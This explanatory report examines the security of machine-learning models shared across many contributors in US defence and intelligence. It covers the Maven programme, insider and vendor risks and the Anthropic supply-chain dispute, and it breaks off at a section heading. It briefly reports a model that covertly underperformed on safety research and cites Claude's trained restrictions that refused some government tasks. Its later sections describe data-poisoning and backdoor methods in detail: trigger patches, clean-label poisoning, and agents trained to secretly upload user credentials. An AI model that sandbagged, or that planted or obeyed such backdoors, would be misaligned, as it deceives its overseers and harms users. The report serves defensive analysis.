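# Security of shared machine-learning models in government, defence and intelligence

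## What does it mean for many analysts to change one government model?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data, and only partly from rules a programmer wrote. Defence and intelligence agencies use such models to find vehicles in satellite images, translate documents and sort through reports. A good model is expensive to build and needs scarce data, so an agency often keeps one in service and lets several teams work on it. Some add images, some correct labels, and others rewrite the code or adapt the model to a new mission. Any of these changes can make the model unreliable, by accident or on purpose, or expose secret information to people who should not have it. Most of the public evidence on these risks comes from the United States and its allies, and much of it from laboratory experiments rather than classified systems.

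### Training, fine-tuning, adapters and merging

A model contains adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training and determine how it turns inputs into outputs. *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers (Lohn, 2020), puts the count at anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions. In a neural network, the design behind modern image recognition and language models, the weights are the strengths of connections between simple computing units.

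Training starts from examples. For a vehicle detector, each example is an image with labels attached, usually a box around every vehicle and the name of its type. The training program runs the image through the model, compares the output with the labels and computes a single number, the loss, which grows with the size of the error. It then adjusts every weight by a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

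The slope is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and the learning rate is a small number that the engineers choose. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0.78. The program repeats this over the whole collection of images, often many times. Each image slightly changes a very large number of weights, so no block of weights in the finished model belongs to one image or one team. Training also cannot separate useful patterns from harmful ones. As Lohn explains, the system picks up whatever the data contain, including human biases.

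Most teams start with an existing model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific data set. A detector that already recognises trucks in temperate farmland might need only a few thousand desert images to work in the desert. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all the model's weights, and it leaves the team with a second full copy of the model to store and maintain.

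An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained for one task and attached to a model whose main weights stay fixed, which avoids the need for a second full copy of the model. In a common design, low-rank adaptation, the adapter consists of pairs of thin grids of numbers, and the product of each pair is added to one of the model's large grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, while a pair of thin grids measuring 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 holds about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. An operator can attach the adapter for one mission and remove it for the next. In model merging, engineers instead combine the weights of separately fine-tuned copies into one model, usually by adding or averaging the changes.

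### From raw data to a working system

The development pipeline is the set of steps and systems that runs from data collection through training and testing to release. For an imagery model, collectors gather pictures from satellites and drones, and labellers mark the objects in them. Engineers clean the data, write the training code and run the training. Testers then measure the model's performance on images it was not trained on. A security team examines the model and the computers that will host it. An authorising official, who accepts the security risk of a government system and permits it to operate, decides whether the model may go into service. Once it is in service, people monitor its performance and send back its mistakes for use in the next round of development.

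The last step makes the pipeline a loop, as the US Department of Defense (DoD), now also called the Department of War, acknowledged in its guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems. The guide warns that these systems may keep changing while in operation, as teams update the training data, add new models or change the technical approach (DoD, 2025). It also advises teams to store models in a secure catalogue, where people on other missions can find them, use them or fine-tune them for new tasks. Under that advice, people outside the original project would routinely reuse defence models, and whoever approved version 1 of a model approved something that others will keep changing.

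Security specialists sort the possible harms under three properties, and DoD applies all three to AI:

- Integrity means that a model and its data have been changed only in authorised ways and behave as intended. A detector that reports tanks as buses because someone altered its training labels has lost it.
- Confidentiality means that a model, its training data and its outputs reach only people allowed to have them. It can fail without any theft of files: Lohn notes that an outsider who studies a model's answers may learn about the data behind it, which matters most if those data are classified.
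- Availability means that the model works when someone needs it. A detector that takes an hour to process an urgent image fails on this count even if its answer is right.

The DoD guide treats integrity and confidentiality as the usual priorities, and contributors do the most damage to these two. A contributor here is any person, team, supplier or automated agent that can change the data, code, settings or weights of a shared model.

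### Maven, a shared model programme

The best-documented case is Maven. The Pentagon started it in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than people could watch. Its early managers borrowed their method from commercial software firms. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, labelling, algorithm development and user feedback ran in repeated cycles, whereas a traditional defence project would have finished each stage before handing it on. In January 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns satellite and aerial pictures into intelligence, took over the imagery side.

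The name Maven now covers two things that press reports often treat as one. NGA Maven produces computer-vision models and their detections, each of which identifies a certain kind of object at a certain place. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's software platform, which shows those detections on a map beside many other sources and lets staff plan strikes from the same screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains the distinction.

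The latest official figures for NGA Maven are from March 2026, when the agency's deputy director testified to a House subcommittee. In that testimony, *National Security Space Programs*, Markham (2026) reported over 30,000 active users, more than 40 tools belonging to the armed services and combatant commands, and millions of detections. Ten months earlier, in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) had reported 20,000 users and more than 35 tools across three security domains (separate networks for different levels of secrecy).

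A larger estimate puts the number of Maven Smart System users at about 80,000. CSIS extrapolated it from a reported 20,000 users in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. Growth at that rate would have produced some 63,000 users by March 2026, about twice Markham's official figure. The two counts may cover different groups of people, but the official one is the safer guide. Both count people who use the models' output. The number who can alter the models is surely much smaller, and the published figures do not include it.

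Labels offer the widest access to a shared model. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told Defense One (2024) that labelling is the essence of machine learning for computer vision. A person identifies an object and records it in a form the model can use. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Whitworth illustrated the difficulty by comparison with an airport passport camera, where the traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the picture. The objects that NGA looks for fill about 0.02 per cent, and their owners are often trying to hide them. In an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, that is a patch roughly 140 pixels on a side. Two competent people can disagree about what such a patch shows, so a wrong label does not stand out as sabotage, or even as a mistake.

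People outside the government do much of this work. The company Enabled Intelligence labels data for Maven and other programmes under a contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. It won the contract in September 2025 (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). NGA officials told Breaking Defense that it was the largest data-labelling project the US government had undertaken. NGA (2024) told bidders that the labels would serve several of its own programmes, the wider geospatial intelligence community and the Department of Defense. A consistent error by one supplier could therefore enter several models at once.

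Analysts contribute too, sometimes as a by-product of their ordinary work. They record what they see in imagery as structured observations, which are entries in a fixed format. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among its aims converting these entries into training labels more effectively and increasing analyst feedback to models. An analyst who logs a missile launcher may therefore be supplying training data without opening any machine-learning tool. CSIS reports that users of the Maven Smart System also confirm or reject labels that the models propose, but it does not say whether those decisions are used in training.

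NGA also shares models and detections with partners for use in their own tools, and says in a separate announcement that it has made sure its models can run on other machine-learning platforms. Some units build their own models. Whitworth described GAMBLER, a field system that lets troops train a model on a target specific to their needs in hours or days, a job that once took months. An official told Defense One (2025) that troops do this on the ground, largely with data from drones and hand-held sensors. NGA also runs an unclassified shared data lake with over 200 users, including engineers, data scientists and developers (NGA, 2025). It has started a pilot scheme to accredit models as their number grows, but central review is hard to reconcile with training models in the field so quickly.

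Responsibility for Maven is divided among the body that produces the vision models, the body that runs the platform and the official who accepts the platform's risk, and the last two roles changed hands, on paper at least, within a year. A memorandum of 9 March 2026 ordered the administration of the Maven Smart System to pass from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and the role of authorising official to pass to the under secretary for research and engineering. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quoted a former senior defence official who suspected that the haste had left security flaws. NGA seems to be keeping its own Maven. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, read the memorandum that way in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the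 cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), but wanted to check. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that by September the Smart System had spread to logistics, force readiness and budgeting data. In November the Pentagon's AI office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office, and Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found experts asking it to publish more about its work.

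### Who can change what

A contributor can alter a model's behaviour in at least seven ways, and some of them never touch the weights.

| Change | What it alters | Who normally can make it |
|---|---|---|
| New data | The examples that training draws on | Data engineers, with the data owner's permission; outside suppliers |
| New labels | The answers that training treats as correct | Labelling contractors; analysts |
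| Code | How the pipeline prepares images, measures error and updates weights | Software and machine-learning engineers; authors of outside code libraries |
| Settings | Values such as the learning rate, or the confidence a detection needs before it reaches a user | Engineers during training; administrators, and sometimes users, in operation |
| Weights | The model itself, through fine-tuning, merging or a replacement file | Engineers with write access to the model catalogue; the original supplier |
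| Adapter | Behaviour on one task, while the adapter is attached | The mission team that trained it; whoever may attach it |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that a language model receives ahead of each user's request | Application developers and administrators |

DoD's guide is fairly clear about who controls data. The owners of projects, data and systems define access policies and grant permissions, data scientists and engineers prepare the data, and cybersecurity teams put the access controls in place. The guide's list of roles has no entry for adapters or system prompts, so local practice settles who controls those. A script that retrains a model every night is as much a contributor as the engineer who wrote it, and the guide also reminds organisations to restrict service accounts, which are automated processes that act on behalf of authorised users.

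The changes differ in how fast they take effect. New data and labels have no effect until the next round of training, which gives reviewers time to check them, but a new threshold or system prompt takes effect immediately. If an administrator raises the minimum confidence for displaying a detection from 0.5 to 0.7, every vehicle the model scored at 0.6 disappears from the analysts' screens, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

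Language models further increase the number of people who can change how a system behaves. CSIS describes Maven Logic, a component of the Maven Smart System that lets people build, test and release functions powered by a language model without writing code. The underlying model has so far been Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, during a contract dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Switching to another supplier's model replaces all the weights at once, while the prompts and functions that users wrote for the old model remain in place.

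### Classification, compartments and need-to-know

Secrecy rules that work for files are hard to apply to a model's weights. The United States sorts classified information into three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know, meaning that their duties require that particular information. Information about especially sensitive sources and methods is kept in compartments, each with its own list of approved people, so two analysts with Top Secret clearances may be unable to read each other's files. Facts that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined, and DoD tells teams to plan for that risk when they assemble data. An administrator can lock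 each file separately, but training mixes all its sources into the same numbers, so nobody can lock away the part of a weight that came from one compartment.

### An invented example: four teams and one detector

In this invented example, an agency has trained version 1 of a vehicle detector on 1,000,000 labelled images. Four teams want to improve the detector.

Team A adds 20,000 images from a new sensor, which brings the collection to 1,020,000. The new images are just under two per cent of the total. Team A cannot write to the model's weights, but its images will affect nearly all of them at the next training run.

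Team B finds that labellers have marked fuel tankers inconsistently, some as military and some as civilian. It relabels the fuel tankers throughout the collection and adds no images.

Team C changes the training code to shrink each image before training, which saves computing time. The change applies to all teams' images.

Team D works on a single region. It keeps the main weights of version 1 fixed and trains an adapter on regional images, which are in a compartment the other three teams cannot access.

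The agency now retrains the detector with the changes from Teams A, B and C to produce version 2. Each of the four teams had tested its own change against version 1, with good results. Operators in the region then attach Team D's adapter to version 2, a combination that none of the teams had tested.

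## Who might corrupt or steal such a model, and what has happened so far?

All four teams in that example meant well. Harm to the same detector, deliberate or accidental, can come from five sources. They differ mainly in how much access they have at the start.

| Source of harm | Access at the start | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned outside source | None inside the agency; control of a web page, data set, model file or code library | The agency, or one of its suppliers, must use the material |
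| Network intruder | None, or a stolen account | The intruder must reach the data or weights and gain permission to copy or change them |
| Malicious insider | A legitimate account and an approved task | The insider must avoid notice |
| Careless colleague | The same as the malicious insider | A mistake must get past the checks |
| Vendor | Full control of the product until delivery | The agency must accept the delivery |

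### Outside sources and network intruders

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker may never need to touch the agency's computers, because they can plant bad data in an outside source and wait for somebody to collect it. At the Black Hat conference in 2023, the security researcher Will Pearce described a cheap way to do this. The images in large public collections are often spread across many web domains, some of which expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace its images, and developers who still trust the address will download the replacements.

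*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) recounts this attack. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme launched by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to find backdoors in models. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. According to the report, it is impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data and ready-made models that modern development relies on. A classified programme that trains only on its own imagery is less exposed, but it may still start from a public model and almost certainly runs some public code.

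In December 2024 attackers put cryptocurrency-mining software into several releases of Ultralytics, a popular public code library for detecting objects in images, by abusing the automated system that builds the releases. The Python Package Index, which distributed them, published an analysis that month. The attackers wanted free computing time, but they could have used the same method to insert code that altered training. Model files pose a similar danger because some formats allow program code to run as soon as someone loads the file. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, allied guidance from March 2026, cites 2025 research in which malicious model files got past the security checks of popular sharing sites.

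Network intruders have more barriers to cross, but the security company Wiz showed in 2024 that these can be weak on commercial AI platforms, where many customers' models run on the same computers. Wiz published findings about Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, in April and about the German software company SAP in July. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, badly configured software stores and unsafe default settings at SAP let Wiz's researchers raise their own permissions and move through the shared system to customers' private files. At Hugging Face, weak separation between customers exposed private models as well as public ones.

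Wiz showed that an intruder could have reached those models, but not that anyone hostile had done so. It reported the flaws to SAP so that the company could fix them. An agency that hosts its own models does not share a platform with other companies, but it can make the same configuration mistakes, and its teams often share systems while holding different permissions.

### Insiders, malicious and careless

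Insiders can corrupt a model more easily than intruders because they are already on the network, know where the model is, have permission to change it and don't look out of place. For example, a member of Team B has an approved reason to relabel fuel tankers throughout a million images. If that person also marked a few hundred military tankers as civilian, the change would look like assigned work by an authorised user in the logs. Insiders often also know which tests the model will face and what those tests leave out.

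The closest public case to sabotage of a shared model comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company alleges that a doctoral intern tampered with code during an internal training project in June and July 2024 because the intern was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. In November, TechNode (2024) reported that the company was suing the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to Insurance Journal (2024), a claim of that size against an intern is unusual in China.

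The scale of the damage is disputed. Posts on Chinese social media had put it at more than 8,000 graphics processors and millions of dollars. ByteDance called that an exaggeration and said no commercial project had suffered, according to an October report by TechNode (2024). The intern was evidently a capable researcher. That December, a paper the intern had co-written, published by a ByteDance department with Peking University, won an award from a leading machine-learning conference (Xu, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, 2024). ByteDance has confirmed the dismissal, but the sabotage is still an allegation.

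ByteDance believed it knew who was responsible, but the culprit is harder to identify when many people edit one model, because a log only identifies an account. If six analysts share a team account, any of the six could have made the change. If the change came through a script that retrains the model every night, it could have come from anyone able to edit the script. The model's weights don't show who made the change either, because they blend everyone's edits.

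Suppose version 2 of the detector starts to miss fuel tankers. The fault could lie in Team A's images, Team B's labels or Team C's code. To find it, engineers might have to retrain the detector repeatedly, leaving out one team's contribution each time. That could identify the harmful change, but it would not show whether anyone intended the harm.

Automated contributors raise the same difficulty. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

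The best public record of staff changing a live system without proper review comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 an employee changed Grok's behaviour without altering its weights, by adding an instruction to the system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company reversed the change, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said the employee had thought it would help.

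Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that answers posts on X, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible.

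Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI traced to an update that had been live for 16 hours in the code around the bot. Almost everything known about what happened inside the company comes from xAI itself. The sequence is still relevant to shared models because a tighter check on prompts did not prevent a failure caused by a code change.

Insiders can also steal, and one case has led to a criminal conviction. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with firms in China. A federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The other cases Reese and colleagues list are civil. In 2019, Tesla accused a former engineer of taking source code for its driver-assistance system to a Chinese competitor,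 and it settled the suit in 2021. Yahoo accused an engineer of taking hundreds of thousands of pages of source code.

These cases involve code and technical documents, and nobody in them is accused of altering a model. They are still relevant to integrity because someone who can copy a training program unnoticed may also be able to edit it unnoticed. Permission to read a file does not always include permission to change it, but many engineers need both.

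### Has anyone poisoned a real model?

Two official publications from early 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether attackers are already corrupting AI systems. In January, Reese and colleagues reported that experiments with TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems. They wrote that most publicly known cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, and that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". In March, NCSC New Zealand published guidance co-signed by agencies from seven countries, including the US National Security Agency. It says earlier joint reporting confirmed that adversaries "are already poisoning AI training data".

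The two statements are compatible because they are about different things. Poisoning is an attack on data, and a backdoor is one possible result. Other results are a general loss of accuracy or a bias on one kind of input, and many attempts probably achieve nothing. The TrojAI report itself mentions a form of poisoning in which people adapted their spam to gradually weaken Gmail's filter. That attack targeted the data of a widely used system and involved no hidden trigger.

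Neither statement is strong evidence on its own. The allied guidance names no victim, attacker or model to support its claim, and adds only that other research from 2025 found several organisations that had suffered data poisoning. TrojAI's null result can be no more reliable than its search, which covered public repositories, used detectors that can miss backdoors, and could not have covered models on classified networks. An agency that discovered a backdoor in one of its own models would also have good reasons not to disclose it.

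A defence programme should therefore treat attempts to poison public data as already happening. Researchers have shown in laboratories that a working backdoor in a military or intelligence model is possible, but there is no public case of one.

### The vendor as a contributor

A vendor sets a model's weights before an agency sees them. In 2026, two US courts considered how much power this gives the vendor, in the dispute over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk.

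American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the designation, and in early March the department issued it under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in the federal appeals court in Washington and the other in a district court in California (Anthropic, 2026).

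The government's case changed during the litigation. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces it from a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of military operations. He also warned that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box with possible hidden biases or backdoors. By 24 March Michael was arguing only that the danger lay in updates, and in later filings the government described a risk of "model poisoning", in which Anthropic might deliberately deliver a subverted new version. *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the government's May brief to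 the appeals court rested on the opacity and speed of AI development and a breakdown of trust.

Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a Claude model is static once deployed to the Pentagon and that the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software; a new version is a newly trained model that completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before approving it for operational use. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer also told the appeals court the government could decline to buy a product that failed to meet its needs.

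This evidence shows that Anthropic could not switch Claude off during a battle. It does less to rule out a poisoned update, because that risk depends on whether the Pentagon's tests would catch one. The same risk exists with every vendor of a large model, as the California court pointed out.

On 27 August that court ruled largely for Anthropic. It noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and added that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. In the court's view, Anthropic's public disagreement with the Pentagon set it apart, and the designation was unlawful retaliation for that disagreement. The court also held that the company did not meet the statute's definition, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

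The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority relied less on secret sabotage than on Anthropic's open practice of training restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed. The California order gives a milder account of one such case, saying that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals in 2025 because it was using the general commercial version, and that Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

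The wording of the two laws helps explain the different results. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so the supplier need not be an adversary. Both rulings can stand because, as the government told the appeals court, the designations were distinct actions under different statutes (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

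The two courts disagree on the law but describe much the same technical situation. A vendor shapes a model's behaviour through training, and the customer may not want some of that behaviour, even when the vendor has announced it. In the arrangement Anthropic described, the vendor has no control over a model after delivery but can shape the next version. The agency's best chance to check the vendor's work is therefore to test each new model before accepting it. Any team that has built adapters or prompts on the old model also has to repeat its own tests.

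On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation upheld on appeal remains in force, although the California ruling struck down the other one.

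## How can one contributor's data or code corrupt the whole model?

A vendor controls all of a model's weights before delivery. Contributors inside an agency usually control much less, perhaps one batch of images or one file of code, but everything they add feeds into the same weights. They can do harm through labels, whole training examples, direct edits to the weights, the code that defines or trains the model, or the file that stores it.

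### Wrong labels

An early demonstration came from Sandia National Laboratories, a US national security laboratory. Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, described a model that learned from 500 examples to sort inspected products into passes and failures. When Kegelmeyer flipped labels at random, accuracy on new products did not fall noticeably until nearly 200 were wrong. When Kegelmeyer instead grouped similar products into clusters and flipped the labels one whole cluster at a time, 100 wrong labels cut real accuracy to about 60 per cent, while the usual check still measured it at around 90 per cent.

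The experiment used cross-validation as its check. Engineers hold back part of the training data, train the model on the rest and score it on the part they held back. Random errors show up because they conflict with the labels on similar examples. If a whole cluster of similar examples is mislabelled, the model learns the false label from some of them and is then scored against the same false label on the others, so the score stays high. The experiment is old and small, but the weakness remains wherever one contractor labels both the training images and the test images.

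### Poisoned examples and triggers

A contributor who can add examples as well as labels has more ways to plant a backdoor. TrojAI's testers did this on a large scale, and Reese and colleagues count 19,264 trained models over the life of the programme, about half with hidden triggers. In early rounds, the testers pasted a coloured polygon onto pictures of objects such as traffic signs and gave those pictures a false label. The trained model classified ordinary signs correctly but misclassified signs with the polygon. The testers could also make a trigger work only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Some triggers tinted the whole image instead of adding a patch that could be found.

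Object detectors can fail in more ways than simple classifiers. A trigger can make the model miss an object, report one that isn't there, draw the box in the wrong place or mislabel the object. In one of TrojAI's test pictures, the detector found every zebra except the one with a patch on it. Similarly, a backdoored vehicle detector could leave a missile launcher off an analyst's map when its crew paints a certain mark on the roof, while still showing the trucks around it.

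The trigger can also be an ordinary part of the scene. In *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of attacks on object detectors, one trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. Reese and colleagues describe a related method in which the attacker only mislabels images that already contain a chosen feature, such as a red car. A labeller could therefore plant a backdoor without permission to add or alter images.

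Reviewing the labels does not always catch the attack either. In experiments with models that detect malicious PDF files, TrojAI inserted a pattern into harmless files and kept their correct label, "harmless". A model trained on these files can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of safety, and may then miss a malicious file that contains it.

### Why the model learns the pattern and the tests miss it

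Training lowers the total loss over all the examples. With poisoned data in the collection, that total has two parts:

total loss = sum over clean examples of loss(output, true label) + sum over poisoned examples of loss(output, attacker's label)

The training program searches for weights that make the total loss small, without distinguishing clean images from poisoned ones. Suppose a collection has 1,019,800 clean images and 200 poisoned ones, and that a model has an average loss of 0.1 on images it handles well and 5 on images it gets badly wrong. A model that ignores the trigger has a total loss of 101,980 on the clean images plus 1,000 on the poisoned ones. A model that has learned the attacker's rule has the same loss on the clean images but only 20 on the poisoned ones. Learning the rule lowers the total by less than one per cent, but it does not raise the loss on the clean images,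 because the trigger does not occur in them.

The update rule for a single weight helps explain why extra clean data may not dilute the poison. An idealised weight that responds only to the trigger has a slope of zero on clean images, so they don't move it. Over one pass through the data, it moves by roughly the learning rate multiplied by the sum of its slopes on the 200 poisoned images. Another million clean images would add many training steps without moving this weight. In real networks, weights respond to several features at once, so clean data do counteract the poison to some extent.

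*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of probability. If a fraction ρ of the data carries the trigger, the model learns from this mixture:

mixture = (1 − ρ) × clean distribution + ρ × triggered distribution

Poisoned examples have the most influence where clean examples are rare. Only 200 of the 1,020,000 images in the collection above are poisoned, but no other images in it contain the trigger.

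Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because test images do not contain the trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) proved a version of this for a very simple classifier, showing that accuracy on clean data changes only with the square of the fraction of training data that is poisoned. If that fraction is 0.0002, its square is 0.00000004, far too small for an accuracy test to detect.

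The analysis also shows that an attacker with fewer poisoned examples can compensate by using a stronger trigger, though a stronger trigger is easier to see. If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong in a model that cannot learn new visual features, but only about three times as strong in a model that learns them, as modern networks do. Experiments on small image collections, including handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, agreed with the theory. According to this analysis, the poisoned fraction still matters, but much less than older estimates implied.

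### How much poison does it take?

Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large language model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents was a smaller share of their data.

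The backdoor was harmless. Each poisoned document contained normal text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and the attack counted as successful if the finished model produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 such documents into the training text at random. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

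The result was similar when the team fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Press accounts of the "250 documents" often leave out the study's limits. Gibberish is easy to teach, and the largest model was small compared with leading systems. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach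 a frontier model to steal data.

Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested more dangerous behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents, language models that can run commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text, about 500,000 documents, to train the agents to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. They then put the models through three stages of clean training.

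The success of the poisoning depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, an agent with 4 billion weights ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent at 600 million weights to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Poisoned and clean models did about equally well on standard benchmarks, averaging 58.5 and 58.3 per cent respectively at the largest size.

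When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. These short documents contained about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Roughly the same amount of poisoned text therefore produced gibberish reliably but the harder behaviour only rarely. Part of the difference may be that Hu and colleagues' model was then trained on clean data, while the gibberish models were not. The 1.4 per cent figure also comes from a single training run, and Hu's team did not test the stronger file-path trigger with 2,500 documents.

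The other experiment poisoned the fine-tuning stage. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents that worked normally until the system date reached 2026, and after that also uploaded the user's credentials without mentioning it. They varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately over 161 training runs. The agents never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 per cent of the data, but usually learned it from about 1,000 or more.

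In these runs, clean data helped to hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models almost never misbehaved without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, this was true of only 7 of 27. The model apparently needs normal examples to learn when to behave normally. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the earlier fine-tuning study that clean data cannot dilute the effect of poisoned examples.

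No single number of poisoned examples is a safe threshold. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor in an adapter worked reliably with 23 poisoned examples on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and with 15 or fewer on one with 7 billion. Even 23 is less than one-thirtieth of the minimum in *SilentCall*.

Whether the absolute number or the fraction matters depends on what the attacker wants:

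- To plant a hidden trigger in a language model, the number of poisoned examples is the better guide, both in initial training and in fine-tuning. How many it takes varies with the behaviour, the trigger and the size of the model.
- To make a model worse in general, the fraction matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that damage to a language model's performance on clean text grows with the poisoned share, roughly as a power law.
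- For object detectors, the published results are mostly in fractions. In *CIS-BA*, the attack on a widely used detector grew stronger with more poison and levelled off above about 0.9 per cent of the training images, with no loss of normal performance. The experiment did not vary the amount of clean data independently, so it cannot show whether the count or the fraction was responsible.

An outsider or a single contributor has reason to poison only a small share of the data to avoid notice, but a vendor or anyone else who builds the whole model does not. As *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a malicious builder could poison much or even all of the data, so a defence that works only at low levels of poisoning is inadequate for checking a supplier.

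Poisoning can also affect confidentiality. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on data and models, cites evidence that poisoning can make it easier to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, which is called membership inference.

### Two hundred bad images in the four-team example

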